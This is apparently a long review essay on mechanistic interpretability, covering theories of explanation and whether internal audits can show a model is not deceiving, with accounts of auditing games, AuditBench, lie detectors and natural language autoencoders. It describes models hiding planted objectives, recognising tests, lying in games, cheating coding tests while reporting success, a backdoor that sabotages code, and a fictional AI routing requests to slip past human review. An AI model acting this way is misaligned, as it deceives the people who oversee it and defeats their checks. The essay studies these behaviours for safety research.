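Kitcher's solution is unification, the view that a good explanation belongs to the set of derivations that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. A derivation based on salt's chemistry covers all salt, hexed or not, so one that mentions the spell adds a pattern without adding any conclusions. Similarly, an account of how people build things explains the flagpole's height and also covers objects that cast no shadow. Unification fits the primitives view well, because one description of induction covers many texts.

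The title of Wesley Salmon's 1990 article, *Scientific Explanation: Causation and Unification*, names both sides of the dispute. Salmon, a philosopher, held that to explain an event is to trace the causal processes that produced it. On this account, the shadow and the spell explain nothing because they cause nothing relevant. To explain why a model continued "Marta" with "Quint", a researcher would follow the information from one position to another, and could test each step by patching. Circuit research does something close to this. The causal account only partly supports the catalogue view, because a trace could pass through any part of the model, but explaining one output requires only the parts on its path.

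A description can satisfy either account and still explain little. The pattern "P, therefore P" yields every true conclusion, so Kitcher has to require that patterns restrict what can fill them. In interpretability, the equivalent is "the network multiplies its activations by its weights", which is true of every model and explains no particular behaviour. A separate causal trace for each prompt is too specific, because it may not apply to the next prompt.

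Ayonrinde and Jaburi want both virtues. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they require a causal chain without unexplained gaps, whose intermediate steps match the model's own. A description that only reproduces the output isn't enough. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by the same pair, adds a measure of how well an explanation E connects separate observations. For two observations, it is

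C(E) = log [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) P(x₂ | E))].

Suppose x₁ is the ability to complete repeated names and x₂ is the ability to complete repeated code. Each has a probability of 1/2 under either of two explanations. If unrelated mechanisms produce the two abilities, the probability that the model has both is 1/4, and C(E) = log 1 = 0. If one mechanism produces both, the model has either both or neither, so the probability that it has both is 1/2, and C(E) = log 2, or about 0.69.

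Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research highly for identifying causes but poorly for unification, because researchers pay more attention to individual circuits than to how they relate. They mention induction heads as a unit that serves many tasks. They criticize the catalogue view more strongly, and wonder whether counting a model's features differs much from naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They accept that sciences often begin with catalogues, but say that someone must eventually build a theory.

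They see promise in compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some value. Running the model on every possible input would give the tightest bound but also the longest proof. A good explanation makes the proof much shorter without loosening the bound too much. This method could test either a catalogue or a library, but as of 2025 nobody knew how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

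What counts as an explanation also depends on the question. Kitcher discusses Bas van Fraassen's idea that "why" questions contain an unstated contrast. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. Likewise, the Texas features explain why a model answers Austin instead of Sacramento. To explain why it answers Austin instead of Houston, a researcher has to describe how the model gets from a state to its capital.

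Kitcher warns against letting the person who asks be the only judge of what counts as relevant, because if any relation can count, any true statement can explain any other. A researcher's purpose can determine the question, but the answer still has to identify something that made the difference.

### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers best understand a neural network through its architecture, objective and learning rule, which together turn a vast amount of data into weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. After training, anyone can inspect every weight, but in 2019 nobody could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out a compact description of the trained network, but they say it should let people write a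 powerful network directly in code, without training one.

Some later work supports this focus on training. Theorists have derived, for example, how the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the length of the context. But repeated runs of the same training code on S₅ produced networks with different representations, so we can't tell from a training recipe which algorithm a particular model uses. Since 2019, small circuits have also met part of Lillicrap and Kording's challenge. A programmer could write by hand the sparse model's circuit for closing quotation marks, though nobody can do that for a whole language model.

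### Complete or useful

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wants researchers to judge partial understanding by what they can do with it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends choosing a long-term goal, such as preventing a model from detecting that it is being tested, and then finding a task that measures progress towards that goal on today's models. He still wants researchers to explore freely, but his team aims to check after about two weeks whether this has produced anything useful.

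Nanda's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers computed a vector by taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could look for misbehaviour again. Nanda says that attempts at near-complete understanding contributed essentially nothing to this result.

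His team's experience with SAEs was similar. They spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve SAEs on measures such as reconstruction, and he doesn't think he learned much. When they tried SAEs on practical tasks, they found them useful for finding unexpected hypotheses about a model's behaviour. Simple probes and steering vectors worked better for detecting or changing a concept the team already had in mind. An incomplete catalogue can be useful for deciding what to investigate, even if other tools usually work better after that.

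Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defends full understanding as a goal. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which shows the programmer only a little and can easily mislead them. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see what the program is doing and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be behaving well only to avoid detection. He also argues that researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. The vector in Nanda's example is open to this objection, since subtracting it from a future model might not have the same effect.

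Gao also thinks researchers can measure their progress on ambitious work. For example, they can replace a model's activations with the values their written explanations predict, and see how much worse the model performs. He admits every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures. His nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

Some sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully explain how a large model works, because a faithful explanation of a very complex system may be too complex to use. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that neural networks are deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Yet standard neuroscience methods failed on the 6502 processor, which is also deterministic and far simpler than a large model. Engineers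 do understand the chip, however, so the problem lay with those particular methods.

The meaning of full understanding is also unclear. No one could keep every detail of a large model in mind. A more modest aim is to be able to answer any question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, and components sometimes compensate when researchers ablate others. Seeking only enough certainty for some purpose is much closer to Nanda's aim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise argue that the precision an explanation needs depends on its use, and that a crude intervention needs less than a guarantee does.

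The remaining disagreement is largely about which research will turn out to be useful. A method can succeed on every task researchers think to measure and still fail on a later model for a reason none of those tasks covered. Gao's approach might reveal that reason in advance, but so far it works only on small models.

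## What would each view need to show that a model is not deceiving?

Researchers can show that a model is able to deceive people by finding one deceptive mechanism in it, but a search that finds none shows much less, because they may have looked in the wrong place. Hubinger points out in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) that someone can answer "what does attention head X do?" by studying one head, but "does X exist in the model anywhere?" is a question about the whole model.

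A rough calculation shows how far apart the two tasks are. Suppose a deception depends on m features, and a catalogue contains a random fraction c of all the model's features. The chance that the catalogue contains at least one of the m is

1 − (1 − c)^m.

If c is 1% and m is 100, this is about 63%, so even a very incomplete catalogue has a fair chance of providing a lead. But if the deception depends on a single feature, a catalogue with 90% of the features still misses it one time in ten. The chance of missing a rare feature is higher than that, because real catalogues are more likely to include common features.

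It's also hard to say what counts as deception. Roughly, a model deceives someone when it leads them to a false belief because that belief serves some end. A false statement alone isn't enough, since the model may be mistaken or writing a villain's lines. Hubinger worries most about a model whose good behavior in training is a pretense. Such a model might misbehave only in situations testers can't reproduce, so he wants to examine its internals. Olah also wanted to rule out "deliberate" failures in particular, but admitted it was very unclear how to define them.

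### Checking every feature

Enumerative safety is the catalogue view's answer. In the version that *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes, a single feature that is harmful or does something unknown is enough to make a model unsafe. Applied to deception, the argument needs four premises:

1. Researchers have found all of the model's features.
2. A model that deceives people has a feature that explicitly represents the deception.
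3. Whoever checks the list will recognise that feature.
4. Checking features one at a time also covers what they do in combination.

If all four are true and the list contains no such feature, the model doesn't deceive anyone.

Nobody has come close to finding all the features of a large model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may have a billion concepts or more. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live latents. Because a dictionary's contents depend on its size and random seed, researchers might not be able to tell when a list was complete.

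### A goal that is written nowhere

Smith doubts that a deceptive model needs a feature for deception, so even a complete list of features might not reveal it. His objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the idea that a system must explicitly represent whatever it acts on. A system can have tacit knowledge, behaving as if it knew something that no part of it stores. Many animals behave as if they were trying to pass on as many of their genes as possible, but they do this through a lot of separate habits. Bacteria also pass on their genes effectively, and nobody expects them to contain a representation of that goal.

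Smith's starkest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which searches through possible sequences of moves before it plays. If it chooses a move after searching 200 moves ahead, it has to store the choice, but it might not store the reasons anywhere.

A much smaller search shows how this can happen. Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and its opponent has two replies to each. The resulting positions are worth 3 or 5 to the program after A, and 9 or 1 after B. If the program scores each move by the opponent's most damaging reply, A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, so it plays A. The program only compared 3 with 1 and has no variable that stands for traps, but a spectator would say that it avoided one.

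The same search could produce a lie. Suppose A is a false report, B is an honest one, and each number is the program's chance, out of ten, of finishing its task after a given reaction from its supervisor. The program sends the false report because 3 is more than 1. It has parts that represent reports, reactions and scores, but none that represents deception.

Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so the example shows only what is possible. A model can also keep part of a plan outside its weights. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie mentions a system that consults a recipe book and follows the recipe. A list of the system's features wouldn't include the recipe.

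Researchers may also look for a deceptive plan before one exists. Segerie quotes Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model needn't have planned its deception in advance, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for ending up in a jungle. A model might behave well simply because that works under supervision, and consider alternatives only when an opportunity comes up.

A defender of enumerative safety can reply that elaborate deception probably needs explicit representations. To sustain a lie through a long conversation, a model has to keep track of the truth, what it has told the listener and what the listener believes. It's hard to see how a collection of habits could do that for any topic and any listener. Smith accepts something similar about chess, since he would be somewhat surprised if a player had no explicit representation of the board. Even the program that sent a false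 report had to represent how its supervisor might react.

This is a good reason to look for representations of other people's beliefs, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. An honest model needs them too, because a tutor can't correct a pupil's mistake without some idea of what the pupil believes. The reply also covers only elaborate deception. If training rewarded a coding model for reporting success, the model might learn to end its reports with "all tests passed" even when they hadn't. People may disagree about whether to call that deception, but the report would mislead users even if the model didn't represent their beliefs.

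Hubinger suggests checking instead for precursors, things a model must have before it can deceive. For example, a model that plans only a short way ahead may be unable to comply with its training for the sake of a later goal. The check works only if deception requires the precursor, and Hubinger acknowledges that a short-sighted model might get around its limit by cooperating with future versions of itself. Representing other people's beliefs would be a poor precursor to check for because any useful assistant does it, even though elaborate deception may well require it.

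### Recognising a dangerous feature

Finding a feature for deception wouldn't settle much either. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking, unsafe code and sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. They stress that their work doesn't show that any of these features is useful for safety. They also think a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits these features take part in.

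Any model that can follow the plot of a thriller has to represent lying, so the claim that a model has no feature for deception would be false of nearly every capable model, including honest ones. Segerie makes a similar point about a feature that responds to guns, which might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns.

That is why Elhage, Hume and colleagues also wanted to know which circuits such features take part in. For example, researchers might try to show that the features a model uses to understand lies in fiction never influence what it reports about its own work. This is a much better goal, but they would need to know every route by which those features could affect a report, which requires far more than a list of the features.

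Other features may mean nothing to the people checking them. The rule in *Securing the Future of GenAI* counts these against the model, which is cautious, but probably no large model today would pass. Checking a billion features at one minute each would take one person about 8,300 years of full-time work, so AI systems would have to do most of it. Olah worried about whether researchers should trust those systems. He thought there were probably ways around the problem, but that many of them would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

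### Deception from ordinary parts

The weakest premise is probably that checking features one at a time covers their combinations. Segerie compares features to atoms, which individually reveal little about how dangerous a molecule is. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, might combine features for the date, the model's location and what its users need. Each feature is harmless on its own, and removing them would make the model less useful. The 12 million live latents in the Claude dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs, and a deception could depend on many more than two latents at once.

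Segerie also cites an argument that a system can be deceptive even if none of its parts is dangerous. In a fictional example, an AI trained to avoid deceptive thoughts is sending instructions to a biology lab and notices that long requests cause delays. The delays occur because human operators are reviewing the requests, but the AI's training stops it from thinking about how to avoid review. It therefore redescribes the delays as an abstract problem about routes and costs, as it often does with ordinary problems. The solution, sending some short requests first and waiting for a particular weekday, gets the long request past the operators, although each step is a normal problem-solving technique. The training didn't change the fact that avoiding review would help the AI with its task, and a good problem-solver may find many ways to take advantage of that fact.

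Combinations are an even bigger problem for the primitives view. Suppose a library has entries for modelling what a listener knows, planning ahead and withholding information. A model might use all three to give a hint without spoiling a puzzle, or use them in the same sequence to hide a mistake from its developers. No entry would be labelled deceptive, and an auditor couldn't distinguish the two cases from the sequence alone. The auditor would have to find out what the model was withholding, from whom and why.

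There are also far too many sequences to check. At one per second, the 312.5 million sequences of five primitives from a library of 50 would take about ten years. Sequences of ten would take about three billion years. A real model presumably uses only a tiny fraction of these, and an auditor could concentrate on that fraction. But the auditor would need a record of which sequences the model uses, which is another long catalogue. A record based on past behaviour would leave out any sequence the model hasn't used yet.

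A rare, special-purpose mechanism might not be in the library. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training data so that the model sabotages code whenever a certain phrase appears, and the mechanism affects one token in ten million. If leaving it out of an explanation raised the loss on that token by 10 nats, the average loss would rise by only a millionth of a nat. Researchers who judged their library by how well it explained ordinary text wouldn't notice that the mechanism was missing.

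To show that a model is not deceiving, both views need roughly the same account of the whole network, including how its parts interact. The catalogue view aims to cover everything. The primitives view is more likely to describe the interactions, but its library of common operations is not meant to be complete.

### Looking for leads

Both views are much more useful for finding deception than for ruling it out. Smith's objection hardly applies to finding it, because he thinks looking for explicit representations is a reasonable way to find examples of worrying behaviour. Suppose a latent related to concealment is active when a shopping assistant recommends a poor product. Researchers could trace what activated the latent, then ablate the latent and see whether the recommendation changes. A change would be important evidence even if they understood almost nothing else in the model.

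A lead like this still needs testing because, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues warn, superposition can make an activation resemble those from known examples of deception when nothing deceptive is happening.

A library would help by suggesting what to look for and where. If a model represented listeners' beliefs in the same place in every conversation, researchers could study that place in harmless conversations and then monitor it in important ones. They could also test a model that hasn't mentioned a mistake by patching in the belief that the user already knows about it. If the model then admits the mistake, it was probably relying on the user's ignorance. If nothing changes, the model may not have noticed the mistake, or it may be using some other mechanism.

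Reuse makes this kind of search practical. Llama-3.1-8B adds months and hours with the same few neurons it uses for plain sums, so what researchers learn from one task carries over to the others. Nobody knows whether models reuse neurons in a similar way when they deceive, which is far more complicated than addition.

### How much can interpretability promise?

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic way to build highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The reasoning was that a sophisticated deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. In 2025 he argued against this view. He thinks its supporters see the flaws in tests of behaviour but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability.

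Some of these flaws are in the methods, which miss things and can't be checked against known correct answers. Others are in the models, which seem to combine clean, understandable structure with many messy rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he isn't sure. He also thinks it is extremely hard to prove that something is absent, and asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. A model might also learn to hide its reasoning from internal monitors.

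One reply to Nanda is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, instead of having to prove that the rest contained no deception. Nanda answered that SAE reconstructions might carry over more than researchers realise, for example in the exact strengths of the latents. He also worried about what might emerge when many individually understandable parts work together. But he mainly doubted that anyone could understand that much of a model. Even Bushnaq and colleagues' small model predicted text much worse when they kept only the pieces marked as necessary.

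Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Other layers include reading a model's written reasoning, checking for inconsistencies between the answers of many copies, and setting up situations that tempt the model to misbehave. Interpretability adds most when it catches cases that the other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 50%. If their failures are independent, only 10% of deceptive models go undetected, but if the probe catches only models that the tests also catch, 20% do.

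Nanda's rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Ten independent layers that each missed half the cases would just reach it, but real layers would probably miss some of the same cases. He is pessimistic about reaching that standard with any current method for AI that is far more capable than people. He is more hopeful about the systems that come before it, and says that large numbers of AI researchers might change this outlook.

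Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a big convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective. He also thought that being fairly confident an early system wasn't sabotaging them might help researchers be more confident about the next one. Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reported that his team was disappointed by progress towards reverse-engineering whole models. Most existing techniques also struggled with the large models and long chains of reasoning that now matter most.

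Amodei is more hopeful. He agrees that external behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception, and compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants researchers to be able to examine a model much as doctors use an MRI scan, and to be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would then treat the problems and examine the model again.

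In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He was optimistic largely because of recent progress in tracing circuits and early exercises in which teams looked for planted flaws. He was less confident that there was enough time, because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

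Amodei and Nanda disagree less than it seems. A method that detects most problems would meet Anthropic's goal even if it fell far short of 99.9%. Amodei also doesn't propose relying on interpretability alone, as Nanda acknowledged after rereading Amodei's essay. They disagree mainly about how good interpretability can become and how much researchers should invest in near-complete understanding.

A medical scan can be valuable without proving that a patient is healthy, and the same could be true here. Suppose 10% of models of some kind are deceptive, and an examination flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. A model that passes then has a probability of deception of

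(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

That is a large improvement on 10%, and it doesn't require a complete list of features or primitives. But it depends heavily on the 90% detection rate, which researchers can measure only on models they already know are deceptive.

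## What have audits of models' internals found?

To get a model that is definitely hiding something, researchers usually plant a behaviour in it and train the model not to admit to it. Other people or AI agents then try to identify the behaviour.

### One model with a hidden objective

Marks and others at Anthropic organised the best-known test of this kind, which they called an auditing game, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues reused the model from this test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), which describes how the model acquired its objective. It was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained partly on fake documents about an Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The biases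 included favouring recipes with chocolate and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it. This result is encouraging for audits with full access, but it doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

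The successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model slip up, and searches of the training data, among other methods. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the successful interpretability tools in this game worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour back to the data behind it.

In July 2025, Bricken and others reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an AI agent won the same game 42% of the time. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own training data but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, it failed with one trained on text without the fake documents. They worry that an SAE may work here as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

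So the dictionary had the crucial entry only because its makers had trained it on the relevant text. A developer could train an SAE on all of its model's training data, but the dictionary might still leave out rare concepts. And if a model developed a bad objective without any documents describing it, the search would find nothing.

### Lies that the labels missed

Auditors could also use a list of features more directly, by checking whether latents labelled as deception are active when a model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game based on Secret Hitler, in which one player secretly leads the fascist team. They gave each model an invented record of earlier rounds and told it that it was the secret leader. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. The rules banned lying, but nobody enforced the ban, and a model that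 told the truth would probably lose.

All 38 models lied at least once, in two to 30 trials each. This is a low bar, since a model that lies in only 10% of trials has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30. Bluffing is part of such games, so the lies don't show that these models would deceive a user. But they are clear examples of a model making a false statement to get an advantage, which the test required.

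In one of Google's Gemma models, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the latents the researchers expected to respond, only one, for secrecy in interactions, did so reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, and the model kept lying. The method did work for ordinary topics, since the model stopped mentioning bananas when they turned down a latent for bananas.

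The labels may be part of the problem. A latent that responds to stories about betrayal may get the label "deception", but a model that lies by saying "I'm on your side" may not be processing anything like a story about betrayal. Or the lie may depend on many latents, in which case changing one would have little effect.

A second experiment put Llama in the position of a stock trader with inside information. Across 149 prompts, it usually refused to make the illegal trade but sometimes made it. DeLeeuw and colleagues compared the SAE activations for these two groups of responses without using labels, and the groups separated clearly in their plots.

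This suggests that a dictionary can hold useful information that its labels don't convey. But some of the plots showed only the latents that differed most between the groups, which guarantees some contrast. In the one dictionary that had labels, the most useful latents concerned quantities, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. They may distinguish responses that make a trade from those that don't, rather than detect lies.

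### Lie detectors and latents

A lie detector trained on examples doesn't need labelled latents, but it might still work better on latents than on raw activations. If a dictionary had one latent for lying in general, a detector trained on one kind of lie could learn to use it and then recognise other kinds. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, July 2026) compared the two approaches at one layer of Gemma-2-27B, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents.

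The table gives each detector's chance of rating a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers trained the first pair of detectors on other data, including 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They trained the second pair on half of the same set of lies and tested them on the other half. The second pair also had the advantage of using activations from just after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive.

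| The model's lie | Trained on other lies, activations | Trained on other lies, latents | Trained on the same lies, activations | Trained on the same lies, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
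| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The latents were no better than the raw activations in either case. Both contain information that can separate lies from honest answers, but a detector trained on some lies works poorly on others. In the last row, the first two detectors did worse than guessing because they tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the equivalent figure for activations was only about 0.14. Reversing that detector's ratings would make it very good, but an auditor would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know to reverse them.

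Moustafa and colleagues tested only one SAE, at one layer, so another SAE might have a latent for lying in general. But their results fit better with separate mechanisms or representations for different lies, each of which a catalogue would have to include.

Another July 2026 paper, Lim, Leow and Chia's *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, reached a more positive result by studying a much narrower behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a random word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP layer, so researchers can trace how one latent affects later ones.

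Lim and colleagues traced connections from words such as "hidden" in the prompt towards the answer. They kept 112 latents that could change whether the model revealed the word. When they suppressed the ten most common of these, the model revealed the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Suppressing only two of the ten, one for confidentiality and one for obscuring information, had the same effect. Suppressing other pairs from the ten made the model reveal the word in 45.8% of these cases on average.

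Finding two latents with so much influence is a success for circuit tracing. But in these prompts, a "deceptive" model is one that obeys an instruction to keep a secret, which it could do by openly refusing to answer. Suppressing a latent for confidentiality may just make the model ignore the instruction, much as suppressing the banana latent kept bananas out of its answers. The intervention was also extreme, because it changed an activation x to x − 5x = −4x, although a latent's activation is normally never below zero. Turning up the top ten latents made half of the secretive responses reveal the word, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

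### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

The result of auditing one model may depend on how its makers planted the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem.

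The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method that showed it good answers or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After investigating a model, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, so each overall percentage comes from 896 runs.

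With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools didn't look inside the model. One made the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format (58.0%), another made it write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third, called prefilling, set the opening words of its answer (51.6%). The tools reached these success rates when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, all three did slightly worse than chat alone.

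Tools that used internal evidence did best on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model.

But SAEs made a large difference to one audit. A model trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight with an SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers then showed the bias. A catalogue should help an auditor in this way, by suggesting topics to investigate with ordinary questions.

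Automated prefilling and text completion did even better on the same model, each finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. SAEs also can't have helped this much often, because seven extra successes in 16 runs on one behaviour add about three percentage points to an average over 14 behaviours, and SAEs hardly improved that average for this type of model.

The SAE test had two limitations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained the SAE on activations from the ordinary Llama model, not the altered models. The agent also saw latents from only 50 general prompts. Even in a complete dictionary, a latent for a rare behaviour may stay inactive until a prompt triggers that behaviour.

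For example, no tool that used internal evidence helped to expose the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. So the agent knew what to test, and it found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in the two versions with milder training.

### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found three main reasons why a tool could produce strong evidence about a planted behaviour without improving the agent's success rate.

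In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. Automatic prompts helped so much because the agent no longer had to decide to use these tools or think of a good way to use them.

Misleading evidence also used up the agents' time. One tool gave them summaries from Petri, an automatic testing program that looks mainly for dramatic misbehaviour such as sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them asked about ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Another tool added a vector meant to make the model more honest. The vector made models report faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

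The third problem matters most for catalogues. It's much easier to check whether evidence fits a known behaviour than to guess an unknown behaviour from the evidence. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE revealed latents about the input and output formats of programming competitions. These latents are an obvious clue to someone who knows about the cheating, but the agent took them as a sign that the model was interested in puzzles and coding, and asked general questions about those topics.

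The amount of information makes this harder. The tool took the 50 strongest latents at each token, so 50 prompts of 20 tokens each would produce 50,000 entries. The researchers had to filter these heavily before the agent could use them. Better agents will probably guess better, but a complete catalogue would give them far more entries to choose from.

### Descriptions without a dictionary

Researchers can instead use an activation oracle, which Anthropic describes as a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. They insert an activation into the oracle's input in place of a word and ask a question such as "Is the model aware it is being tested?" They train the oracle on cases where they already know the answer, for example because an instruction in the original prompt determined it.

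In AuditBench, an oracle helped the agent discover the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with eight for the SAE. But oracles sometimes give made-up answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A leading question can make such answers more convincing because it suggests what kind of answer to give. Small changes to a question also moved the scores of an oracle the researchers trained by about ten percentage points.

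Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which the same researchers introduced in May 2026, remove the question. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the error

L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference between its output and h. The verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that leads to a small difference. Unlike an SAE, a verbalizer isn't limited to a fixed dictionary.

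L does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions kept improving. The first stage of training therefore teaches both copies from summaries that Claude writes after reading a passage and imagining what a model would be thinking at that point. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far. By the end of training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30–40% after the first stage.

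The researchers then returned to the model from the auditing game with a new agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the fake Oxford documents. Anthropic reports that with the NLA and no access to the training data, the agent found the hidden objective in 12–15% of runs. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

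In this game, the SAE had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that idea and sometimes the fake study. This is partly because an NLA begins as a copy of the model it describes, so this one already contained some information about the study. That helps an auditor but makes it harder to tell whether a statement reflects the activation or information already in the NLA. Success also depended on the layer, since an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

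### How often the descriptions are false

NLAs often produce false statements about the text the model is reading, which researchers can catch by checking the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a source that the passage didn't mention. Its statements about the theme of a text were correct 64% of the time, but those about details were correct only 24% of the time. Statements that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. Researchers can't check statements about the model's thoughts against the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and test them by other methods.

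Some of those tests worked. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout the NLA's description, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the end of the first line. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house", though the sentence didn't always make sense.

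A later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, gives more reason for caution. Other researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and started another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The second NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first, although 99.3% of its statements didn't fit the text. Even for the ordinary NLA, the share of statements that fit the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during the stage that improved its reconstructions.

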